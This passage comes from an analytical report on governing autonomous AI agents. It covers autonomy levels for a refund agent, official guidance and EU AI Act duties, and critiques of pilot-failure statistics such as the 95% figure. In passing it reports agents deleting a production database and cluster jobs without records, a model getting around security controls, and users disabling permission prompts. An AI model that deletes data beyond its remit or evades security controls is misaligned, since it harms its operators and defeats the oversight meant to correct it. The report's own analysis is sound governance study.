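so a clean run of 300 is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. At that rate, wrong decisions on 200 refunds of $30 would cost at most about $60 a day, even if every error were an overpayment. Approving each refund by hand, at a minute apiece, would take more than three hours. For small refunds, promotion looks reasonable.

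The same run may provide almost no evidence about large refunds. If only 10 of the 300 requests were for more than $500, a perfect score on those 10 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%. An agent can have different levels for different tasks, so the company should promote it for small refunds and keep it at level 3 for large ones.

Ordinary requests also can't show how the agent will respond to fraud. Once a customer finds wording that produces a refund, others may copy it, and the error rate from the trial no longer applies. Before promoting the agent, the company needs a separate test in which people try to cheat it. The company also needs limits in case the test misses something. Small refunds come to about $6,000 on a normal day, so a daily limit of $9,000 leaves room for busy days and caps the loss on a very bad one. A limit per customer would catch someone who splits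 a large claim into several small ones.

### Moving an agent down

Some events, such as paying a refund that matches no order, should end the refund agent's autonomy at once. A gradual rise in errors is harder to detect. Suppose staff check 50 randomly chosen refunds a week and demote the agent when they find three or more errors. If the true error rate stays at 1%, they will wrongly demote the agent about once in 70 weeks. If the rate rises to 5%, they have a 46% chance of catching the change in any given week and a 71% chance within two weeks. Checking more refunds would catch it sooner but take more staff time.

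A new model, a rewritten prompt or an extra tool can invalidate the old evidence about an agent. The company could run the changed agent on a few hundred past requests, with payments switched off, before letting it keep its level of autonomy. If it does worse on those requests than before, it goes back to level 2 or 3 until somebody fixes the problem.

Demoting an agent also requires staff to take over some of its work. If the agent drops from level 4 to level 3, someone has to approve 200 more refunds a day. A company that has reassigned all its refund staff can't do this. It will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running, and if it switches the agent off instead, refunds will pile up. Gartner predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027. Whether or not that proves right, a company can prepare by deciding in advance who would take over the work.

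### Against one rule for every agent

Applying the same strict controls to every agent makes the rules easy to explain and audit, and nobody can avoid a control by describing an agent as harmless. But if a tool that summarises documents needs the same months of review as one that pays suppliers, employees may build their own or paste the documents into a personal chatbot account. Gartner calls this shadow development. It leaves the company worse off than a light review would have, because an unregistered agent has no agreed limits, no owner and perhaps no logs.

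Gartner gives no figures for how often strict rules cause this. Better evidence exists of people bypassing controls inside approved tools. Many Claude Code users, for example, wrote allow-rules or switched off permission prompts. Strict review of harmless actions also adds to approval fatigue.

Trusting every agent with the same broad access saves time and money until something goes wrong. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the production database using a token that had far more access than its purpose required. Most tasks never use such access, so a long record of safe runs can make broad trust seem safer than it is.

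A weakness of proportionate control is that somebody has to assign the ratings. A team that wants to launch an agent quickly has a reason to rate it low, and a correct rating becomes wrong when someone adds a connector. The company can reduce both problems by basing the rating on the agent's actual permissions instead of its description, and recalculating it whenever those permissions change. It can also require a few simple controls for every agent, whatever its level, including a registered identity, a named owner and a log.

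### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, written for companies that deploy agents, on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help end users act responsibly. On the last point, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that users should know what an agent can do, what data it can reach and what they are responsible for. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that IMDA revised the framework in May, using feedback from more than 60 companies. The new version has more on groups of agents,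 agents from third parties and automation bias.

The national cyber agencies are more cautious. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published by CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, tells organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to plan for this by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by the technology vendor TinyFish. According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption* (2026), the agencies recommend never giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk tasks.

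That would keep many agents well below level 4, but the agencies probably don't mean the limit to be permanent, since the quoted advice applies until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, also describes a progressive approach that starts with lower-risk tasks. The refund agent could fit this advice if it began with small payments and could see order numbers and amounts but no card details.

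The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a different kind of document. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote its main report on priorities for AI safety research, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and describe it as "not a policy document". A companion report on agents sets out ten principles:

- **Design and development:** least privilege, traceable identity and auditability.
- **Testing and deployment:** validated deployment, resistance to attack and stability among multiple agents.
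- **Operation:** runtime assurance, the ability to interrupt an agent, legibility (making its behaviour understandable) and human oversight.

Bengio and colleagues say the evidence behind these principles varies considerably. Some principles already have workable tools, while methods for groups of agents and for agents assembled from many suppliers' parts are still being researched. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which puts much of the blame on organisations that didn't use them.

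The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started with a narrower set of problems. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, covers security, identity and how agents work with other systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). NIST's early steps were mostly requests for information. The law firm Pillsbury describes sessions to collect views from finance, health care and education, and a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise their actions.

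Singapore's framework, the cyber agencies and the Consensus all recommend limiting an agent's reach before it starts work. Singapore's framework and the Consensus also call for people to remain responsible for what it does, and the Consensus and NIST both raise concerns about identity. The documents aren't independent, which weakens this agreement as evidence. An IMDA official sat on the Consensus's steering committee, and the Consensus's companion report draws on existing governance frameworks and input from the leading developers.

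None of the four is binding. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that ignores the guidance may find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act is binding, though its duties on logging and human oversight cover only systems it classes as high-risk, and they haven't started to apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Much of the older advice still gives the original date, including Kaptein and colleagues' from March.

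The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas covered by the Act's Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

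An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, while the refund agent probably wouldn't be. But if the company also had the refund agent use its records to rate customer-service staff, that use could fall under the employment category. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly, and that a system's intended purpose is central. According to Enzai, an AI governance company, the draft treats several agents working towards one high-risk decision as a single system, so splitting the work among agents doesn't avoid the rules. The guidelines aren't binding, but Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects national authorities to follow them.

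An exception covers systems in the Annex III areas that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that relies on it must still document its assessment and register the system.

### Who must log and oversee

The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or have it developed under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. A company that builds a high-risk agent and puts it into service for its own use counts as both, so it has both sets of duties.

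Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system operates. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, and it doesn't mention protecting the log from alteration. A log could therefore satisfy much of the article's wording and still lack the approvals and delegations that an auditor would want.

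Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum can be too short. Anthropic's earliest break-in during security tests went unnoticed for about seven months, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs of the break-in left to review.

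Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which is the same principle as Gartner's scale. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. For most systems, the article doesn't require approval of each action, so it doesn't rule out a level 4 agent. However, a stop button that leaves a batch of payments half finished might not meet the requirement for a safe stop.

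Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. They must report serious incidents and, before using the system at work, tell the affected employees. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. A company should be able to name the reviewer and show what that person can decide, when they must intervene and whom they contact next.

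Systems on the market before the new dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. Agents may lose this exemption sooner than other software because developers often replace an agent's model or add tools, and either could count as a significant change.

### Office agents outside the high-risk class

Many ordinary office agents, including ones that write reports or fix code, will probably fall outside the high-risk class, but parts of the Act still apply to them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* confirms that agents are subject to the rules for AI systems, including the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that deal with people or generate content. Under these rules, customers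 must generally be able to tell that the refund agent is an AI system. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking generated content as artificial.

Every provider and deployer must also take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with its systems. The July regulation softened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. This training seems a good opportunity to teach supervisors what an approval request leaves out, since a general AI course is unlikely to make them better at spotting a bad refund.

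EU data protection law applies to personal data whatever an agent's risk class. A report-writing agent that emails customer records to the wrong person can put its company in breach of that law, even if the AI Act did not require anyone to log the email.

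## What the figures on failed pilots measure

Gartner supported its autonomy scale with a forecast that many companies will have to reduce their agents' autonomy or switch them off. News reports have put the share of AI pilots that fail at 42%, 75% and 95%. Most of these figures are shares of companies rather than pilots, and they are based on different definitions of failure.

### Five outcomes that count as failure

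Suppose a company has tried ten agents. Four trials are still running, managers cancelled two, and the other four agents went into production. The company withdrew one of these after it emailed confidential figures to a customer, and made another go back to asking for approval before each action. The last two work as planned, but the finance department can trace extra profit to only one of them.

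| What somebody might count | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials that haven't led to production | 6 of 10 |
| Trials cancelled before production | 2 of 10 |
| Production agents withdrawn after an incident | 1 of 4 |
| Production agents reduced in autonomy | 1 of 4 |
| Trials that haven't led to measurable profit | 9 of 10 |

A researcher could honestly report a failure rate of 20% or 90% for this company. In surveys that count companies instead of trials, it would be a success if the measure is having agents in production, and a failure if the measure is ever having withdrawn or demoted one.

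Some of these outcomes aren't really failures. Companies run pilots to find out whether an idea works, so a pilot cancelled early because the idea was bad can be worth the money. The four unfinished trials may still succeed. A demotion may mean that monitoring caught a problem in time. The agent that leaked the figures was already past the pilot stage, so its withdrawal doesn't help explain why pilots stall.

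### Where the 95% comes from

The most famous figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which claims in its summary that 95% of organisations are "getting zero return" on generative AI. Challapally, Pease and colleagues produced the report with Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents.

*The GenAI Divide* draws on evidence collected between January and June 2025: interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, survey responses from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. It describes its findings as preliminary. Because it covers generative AI tools in general and presents agents as the remedy for the failures it describes, it is poor evidence about how often agents fail.

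The 95% figure appears to come from subtracting from 100% the 5% shown for task-specific tools at the end of a chart. Task-specific tools are those a company builds or buys for a particular kind of work. The chart also covers general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT.

| Stage | Task-specific tools | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 60% | 80% |
| Piloted | 20% | 50% |
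| Successfully implemented | 5% | 40% |

In their summary, Challapally and colleagues describe the task-specific percentages as shares of organisations. On that reading, 80% of organisations never piloted a task-specific tool, so they had no pilot that could fail. Among those that did, the success rate was

5 / 20 = 25%

which is five times the rate in the headlines. For general-purpose models, the same calculation gives 80%. The gap between 25% and 80% may owe something to a stricter test, because the note that defines success under the chart mentions only task-specific tools.

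The 25% is very uncertain. Challapally and colleagues don't give the number of organisations behind the chart, and they warn that sample sizes vary by category. If the chart covers only the 52 organisations they interviewed, about ten ran pilots and two or three succeeded. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the chart also includes the 153 survey responses, about 41 ran pilots and ten succeeded, and the range would be roughly 12% to 40%. Both ranges assume a random sample, but people who answer surveys at conferences aren't a random sample.

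It also doesn't follow that a quarter of pilots succeeded. If ten companies ran four pilots each, and three companies got one tool each into production, 30% of companies succeeded but only 7.5% of pilots did. Challapally and colleagues separately claim that just 5% of "integrated" pilots were extracting millions in value, but that is a much higher standard than reaching production, and they don't show how they arrived at the 5% figure.

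### Several definitions of success

In the summary, the 5% are organisations that reached production with a task-specific tool. The note under the chart uses a stricter definition, counting a tool as successfully implemented only if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix defines success as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators, and reports that the researchers measured return on investment six months after the pilot.

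A contract-drafting tool that saves each lawyer ten minutes a day would succeed by the summary's definition if it had reached production. It would probably fail the test under the chart, because few people would call ten minutes a marked effect. By the appendix's definition, the result would depend on whether anyone had set a target. A tool can fail under any of these definitions and still produce some return.

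The study's dates are also a problem. The research ended in June 2025, so a six-month follow-up was possible only for pilots finished by the end of 2024. Yet Challapally and colleagues found that companies with more than $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation. A company of that size starting a pilot in October 2024 would normally still have been working on it when the study ended. The researchers acknowledge that six months may be too short, and that their success rates may therefore be too low.

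Two other figures in the report are hard to reconcile with the chart. Challapally and colleagues write that tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. Any mixture of the two should give an overall rate between 33% and 67%, well above 25%, let alone 5%. A table on the same page labels almost the same numbers as shares of deployments, and they add up to 99%. The figures may therefore show who built the tools that succeeded rather than how often each kind succeeded.

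### What the press reported

Estrada (2025) brought the figure to a wide audience with *MIT report*, published in *Fortune* on 18 August. The headline was that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing. Estrada wrote that about 5% of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration". That criterion is narrower than any definition in the report, since a tool that only cuts costs wouldn't meet it.

Estrada also described the sample as 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, instead of 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. The reason for the difference isn't clear, although Estrada had interviewed the lead author. Three days later, Kahn (2025) repeated the larger numbers in the same magazine, in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*. Both journalists also wrote that in-house tools succeeded only a third as often as purchased ones, which would be about 22%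 of the time. In-house tools succeeded half as often according to the report's own figures.

Kahn considered the 95% figure broadly in line with earlier findings, and cited one from Capgemini in 2023 that 88% of pilots failed to reach production. But a pilot can reach production and still have no visible effect on profits, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

### The critics' case

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the report several times and couldn't find where the 95% came from. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, posted the week of the press coverage, Werbach (2025) objected that Challapally and colleagues give almost no information about the organisations or the survey. They describe their deployment figures as "directionally accurate", which is an odd basis for such a precise claim. Werbach's most telling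 point is that the appendix lists an interview question about whether the organisation has seen a measurable return from any generative AI deployment, but the report never tallies the answers. Werbach called on NANDA to release the full data or retract the report.

The analyst Raynovich (2025) points out in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that the report doesn't make clear whether its 5% is a share of all organisations, of those that investigated a tool or of those that piloted one. The summary's wording suggests all organisations, but elsewhere the report applies the 5% to tools and to pilots. Raynovich also argues, less convincingly, that a 95% failure rate is impossible because his firm's database has more than 130 case studies in which companies report gains. He admits that the database favours successes, and if 3,000 companies tried AI and 95% of them failed, 150 would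 still have successes to report.

Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calculated the 25% rate in 2026 and argued that it's impressive, given the strict test and the weak models of 2024. His correction slightly overstates the success, because he treats a quarter of organisations as a quarter of projects and says these projects quickly turned a profit, although a marked gain in productivity was enough to count.

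The critics also point to a conflict of interest. Challapally and colleagues conclude that most AI tools fail because they don't learn from use or fit into existing work. They recommend agents with lasting memory, name NANDA among the frameworks that could support such agents, and warn that companies have little time left to choose. According to Wiblin, all four authors were working on agent systems, at MIT, at Microsoft or at a start-up. Kahn saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the results. The conflict of interest is a good reason to want to see the data, though it doesn't by itself make the figures wrong.

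None of the four authors seems to have replied to Werbach in public or released the data. Without the data, nobody can use the same research to calculate a better figure than 95%. In December 2025, Kimberly Allen, MIT's executive director of media relations, wrote that MIT investigators had taken part but that the work was unpublished and hadn't been peer reviewed. Werbach stressed that the study's flaws aren't evidence that pilots succeed.

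### Two forecasts from Gartner

Gartner has published two predictions with 40% in them that are easy to confuse. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027, and listed inadequate risk controls as one of three possible reasons. In May 2026, it predicted that 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027, after incidents in production exposed gaps in governance.

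The earlier forecast concerns projects, many of which would never reach production. The later one concerns companies whose agents are already there. The difference is larger than it looks. Suppose a company runs 50 autonomous agents, and each has an independent 1% chance of being demoted. The chance that the company demotes at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

so the later forecast could come close to being right even if companies kept 99% of their agents at full autonomy. A 40% cancellation rate would mean losing 20 projects out of 50.

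Neither press release gives a basis for its percentage. The 2025 release includes a poll from that January of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% conservatively and 8% not at all, while the other 31% were waiting or unsure. The poll covers only investment, so it can't support a forecast of how many projects companies will cancel. The 2026 release discloses no survey, sample or method. Gartner may have better evidence in the reports it sells to clients, but outsiders can only treat both numbers as expert guesses.

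It will also be hard to tell whether the forecasts come true. "By 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. Gartner doesn't say whether its 40% is a share of all enterprises or only of those with autonomous agents. To check the 2025 forecast, somebody would have to decide which projects involve agents. Gartner complains of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel chatbots and older automation as agents. It estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agents are genuine. A relabelled chatbot project that was cancelled might therefore count towards the 40%.

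According to the trade site APMdigest, Gartner had earlier forecast that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept (a small trial of whether an idea works) by the end of 2025. That date has passed, and survey results from 2025 make the forecast look plausible, although they don't measure quite the same thing.

### How many projects companies abandon

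The research and data company S&P Global (2025) found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before they reached production had risen from 17% to 42% in a year. The average organisation scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept. CIO Dive reports that the survey had more than 1,000 respondents in North America and Europe.

These figures are better than NANDA's because S&P Global asked about abandonment directly and had many more respondents. The 42% is a share of companies, although Kahn reported it as the share of generative AI pilots that companies had abandoned. The 46% is the average share of projects abandoned per organisation, so a company with two projects presumably counts as much as one with 200. If one company scraps nine of its ten projects and another scraps two of its 100, the average of 90% and 2% is 46%, but together they have scrapped only 11 of 110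 projects, or 10%. S&P Global's average overstates the share of all projects abandoned if companies with few projects abandon a larger share of them, and understates it if companies with many projects do.

The stage at which projects ended isn't entirely clear either. In another account of the same survey, S&P Global describes the 46% as projects scrapped between proof of concept and "broad adoption". A tool that one department used for a year and then dropped might fit that description, even though it had reached production.

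Abandonment rose while use was also growing. Among organisations investing in AI, the share with generative AI in production went from 41% to 60% over the same year. Companies were probably trying many more ideas, so the numbers they dropped and kept could both rise. The surge in abandonment is evidence that many trials failed, but it doesn't show that companies were getting worse at using AI.

### How many agents reach production

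Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in August and September 2025. A quarter said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. A year after the survey, The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) reported this quarter of respondents as a quarter of pilots.

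Deloitte's result gives only a loose estimate of the share of experiments that reached production. The average could be as low as 10%, if a quarter of the organisations had deployed exactly 40% of their experiments and the rest none, or as high as almost 55%, if that quarter had deployed everything and the rest just under 40%. The headline's 25% lies inside this range, but so does 50%. Deloitte's question also covered AI of every kind and counted experiments still under way. In the survey, 54% of respondents expected to reach the 40% mark within three to six months, which suggests that many regarded their pilots as unfinished rather than failed.

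For *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). At companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share was 22%, almost unchanged.

The rise at large companies is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly every pilot fails. It doesn't give a success rate, though, because Tinkoff and colleagues counted organisations at a certain stage and didn't track what happened to individual pilots. A company that is scaling one agent may have dropped 20 others. The use of agents is also still patchy. No more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling them in any one function, such as IT or marketing.

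The results for profit were worse than those for deployment. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as in 2025, and about 6% reported an effect that was both significant and at least 5% of earnings. A headline could present these figures as a failure rate of 63% or 94%. Yet 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. Those gains may be too small or too scattered to show up in the accounts, or people may overestimate how much time they save. Many respondents probably also don't know how AI has affected their employer's earnings, since the survey included staff at every level.

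### The figures side by side

Every organisation in the table has something to gain from companies' worries about AI.

| Source | Population | Outcome | Date of evidence or forecast | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues | Organisations, probably between 52 and 205 | 5% succeeded with a task-specific tool, or a quarter of those that piloted one | January–June 2025 | Develops agent infrastructure |
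| S&P Global | More than 1,000 respondents | 42% of companies abandoned most AI initiatives before production | Published in 2025 | Sells research and data |
| Deloitte | 3,235 leaders | 25% had moved at least 40% of AI experiments into production | August–September 2025 | Sells consulting |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people, 595 of them at large companies | 40% of large companies and 22% of smaller ones were scaling agents | May–June 2026 | Sells consulting |
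| Gartner, 2025 | Agentic AI projects | More than 40% cancelled by the end of 2027 | Forecast, June 2025 | Sells research and advice |
| Gartner, 2026 | Enterprises | 40% demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 | Forecast, May 2026 | Sells research and advice |

None of these rows gives the share of agent pilots that reach production. To measure it, somebody would have to list pilots as they start, define what counts as production, and check each one a year or two later. Asking executives afterwards is easier, but they may forget small trials or leave out embarrassing ones.

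The figures also don't show that AI pilots fail more often than other software projects, because none of them comes with a matching figure for ordinary IT. A fair comparison would need projects at the same stage, judged after the same length of time. Companies usually start a payroll system intending to finish it, while many AI pilots are cheap experiments that nobody has promised to continue, so more of the pilots would probably end early even if the technology worked equally well. Wiblin notes that new business technology often takes years to affect profits. A payroll system judged six months after its trial might also look unsuccessful.

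## Whether missing governance explains the failures

Even an accurate failure rate wouldn't explain why pilots end. Many companies that sell AI software or advice say that missing governance is a leading reason. *State of AI Agents* (2026), from the data and AI company Databricks, makes this case and calls governance "the precondition" for running agents at scale. *Global AI Pulse* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, says there is "no agentic future without governance that can keep pace". *Why AI coding agents keep stalling before production* (Whiteley, 2026) offers governance controls as the fix, and *Autonomous AI Agents Rush Hits Enterprise Governance Wall* (Roscoe, 2026) makes a similar argument.

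The strongest version of the claim is that many agents are good enough for their jobs but never reach production, or don't stay there, because the company lacks the controls that would let a responsible person accept the risk. On this view, the same agents would have succeeded if the company had limited their access, kept proper records and prepared a way to undo mistakes. The claim doesn't cover agents that would have failed however well they were governed.

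### Four ways governance could end a project

Security or legal staff may refuse to let an agent use production data. An executive whom Challapally and colleagues interviewed wouldn't risk client data "mixing with someone else's model", whatever the vendor promised. But the executive was explaining how to choose a vendor, and the researchers don't link the remark to a pilot that ended. A refusal can also lead to a redesign. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that some companies' security policies banned certain outside software libraries, so the teams building agents wrote their own replacements.

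A project could also end because nobody can show what the agent did. In KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), 75% of US business leaders named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents. That makes such a failure plausible, but it isn't an example of one. The closest documented case is probably the Anthropic subagent that deleted jobs on a cluster and left no monitoring record. Anthropic added controls in response and still uses agents.

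The third possibility is that an incident leads a company to withdraw its agent. Gartner's forecast that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission agents assumes this will be common. When OpenAI's long-running model got around security controls, the company paused internal access only temporarily. After the deletions at PocketOS and SaaStr, the providers involved also changed their controls and carried on.

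Finally, a company may restrict an agent so heavily that it becomes useless. In ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail*, the Gartner analyst Shiva Varma says that over-restricting simple agents is a common failure mode, but gives no named example. Tests do show this effect. In one, agents finished far fewer tasks under AC4A's permissions than under Progent's. But six of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had restricted their agents to read-only operations and still found them useful enough to deploy.

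Governance problems have delayed or changed projects in documented cases, but it's hard to find a case where they clearly ended one. This may partly be because companies seldom publish their reasons for cancelling a pilot. A security team's refusal, unlike a deleted database, usually leaves journalists with nothing to report.

The claim also becomes too flexible if both too little and too much control count as governance failures. It would then be supported by an agent withdrawn after an accident and by an agent that never had enough access to cause an accident. Testing the claim would require stating in advance which controls a pilot lacked and how adding them should change the result.

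### Older explanations

Companies had trouble getting AI projects to work before they had agents. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, for which researchers interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. They identified five main causes:

- People misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem that AI was supposed to solve.
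- The organisation lacked the data to train a useful model.
- It cared more about using the latest technology than about solving a real problem.
- It lacked the infrastructure to manage data and put models into use.
- The problem was too hard for AI.

Better governance might have helped with the infrastructure, but it wouldn't have made an impossible problem solvable. The interviewees were mostly people who build models, which may be one reason failures of leadership feature so prominently. They had mostly worked on systems that made predictions or classified data. A model that forecasts demand can't delete a database, so the interviewees had less reason to mention permissions or rollback.

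People often cite RAND's report for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail. TechSpot presented this as the report's finding, but RAND attributed it to "some estimates" in its newsletter. The report's interviews were about why projects fail, so they couldn't have produced a failure rate.

### Cost, fit and data

Unclear value remains a strong alternative explanation for the failures. In November, Hale (2026) reported in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. If a firm hasn't agreed what an agent is for, it can't tell whether the agent is worth keeping, however good its controls are.

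Gartner (2025) found a similar pattern in a survey of 360 leaders responsible for business software. Only 14% strongly agreed that their IT staff, business users and leadership were aligned on which problems AI would solve. Those leaders were more than three times as likely to find significant value in generative AI tools. But that group was only about 50 people, and those whose tools worked well may have remembered more agreement than there was.

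Costs can also end a project that works. An agent that saves an employee $5 of time but costs $8 to run and check isn't worth deploying. Many companies may not notice the loss until late. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) found that only 26% of organisations had full, real-time information on what their AI systems cost to operate. In the same survey, 35% of leaders regarded managing AI costs, or understanding how vendors charge for use, as a barrier.

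Challapally and colleagues call it a myth that "model quality, legal, data, risk" hold AI back, and blame poor fit with daily work instead. One lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafts because she could guide it towards what she needed, and a better audit trail wouldn't have changed her mind.

Challapally and colleagues also asked executives and users at 52 organisations to rate how often various barriers arose. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first, followed by concerns about output quality, poor user experience, lack of executive sponsorship and difficulty managing change. Governance isn't among these top barriers, which counts against it as the leading cause. But output quality came second, which fits badly with calling model quality a myth. Challapally and colleagues explain this by arguing that good models give poor results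 when they lack context.

Research on in-house projects suggests a similar explanation. In Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*, the engineering professor Arvind Karunakaran suspects that something goes wrong in the earliest dealings between developers and other employees. If developers misunderstand the work at that stage, they may build a tool nobody wants.

Data problems can stop an agent from working even when people want to use it. A refund agent can't check an order if the order system has no interface for other software, or if half the delivery dates are wrong. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), 82% of leaders named the quality of their organisation's data as a barrier to their generative AI goals.

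### What the developers of working agents report

*Measuring Agents in Production* is probably the best study of how companies get agents into use. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six with pilots serving real users. They also surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about "deployed" agents, which include pilots as well as systems in production.

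Reliability was the biggest challenge. The researchers asked respondents to rank five categories of difficulty, and 29 people with deployed agents answered.

| Category | What it includes | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Core technical performance | Reliability, robustness, scale, speed, computing resources | 38% |
| Compliance and user trust | Privacy, regulation, adoption by users | 17% |
| Transparency and governance | Explanations, fairness, accountability | 3% |
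| Data and model integrity; system integration and validation | Data quality, versions kept for audits, old systems, testing, security | The remaining 41% or so |

The 3% represents one respondent. With so few answers, the true share ranking technical performance first could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 58%. The categories also split up what this report calls governance. An engineer worried about attacks on the agent would choose system integration, and one who couldn't reconstruct an old version for an audit would choose data integrity. The 3% therefore understates how many teams had trouble with governance as this report defines it, but the result still suggests that performance troubled developers more than accountability did.

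The interviews support this. Teams said they prioritized quality and correctness over security, and often relied on the agent's design to keep it safe. For example, one agent investigated faults in computer systems and wrote reports, but left repairs to engineers. Other teams ran agents in sandboxes or gave them a simplified interface that hid the details of the production system.

Testing was also difficult. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal set of test tasks with known answers and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparisons between versions. A team building an agent for insurance approvals might learn about a mistake only when a patient's approval was late or somebody lost money, so it can have trouble showing that its agent is reliable even if it is.

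The study can't show why agents fail, because it concentrates on those that reached users. Suppose 100 companies each start a pilot. Security staff stop 40, another 20 fail because the agent makes too many mistakes, and 40 reach users. A survey of those last 40 might find that reliability is their biggest remaining problem and that none mention being stopped by security staff, even though security staff ended twice as many pilots as unreliability did.

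Survivorship bias could also make simplicity look more helpful than it is. A public summary of *Measuring Agents in Production* says the best agents are deliberately simple, but failed agents may have been just as simple. Someone would need to compare the two groups to find out whether simplicity helps.

### Are short runs a form of governance?

Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their deployed agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and almost half reported fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows, in which developers fix the main sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and that agent ran inside a sandbox with strict automated tests.

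Agents can fall within the 68% for reasons other than close human control, so the figure is not good evidence for governance. Some runs are short because the task is short. The interviewed teams also limited steps because agents planned inconsistently or took too long to respond. A person may also intervene only to supply a missing fact.

Short runs do make unreliable agents more usable. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and one mistake spoils the result. If errors are independent, its chance of completing n steps correctly is

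0.98ⁿ

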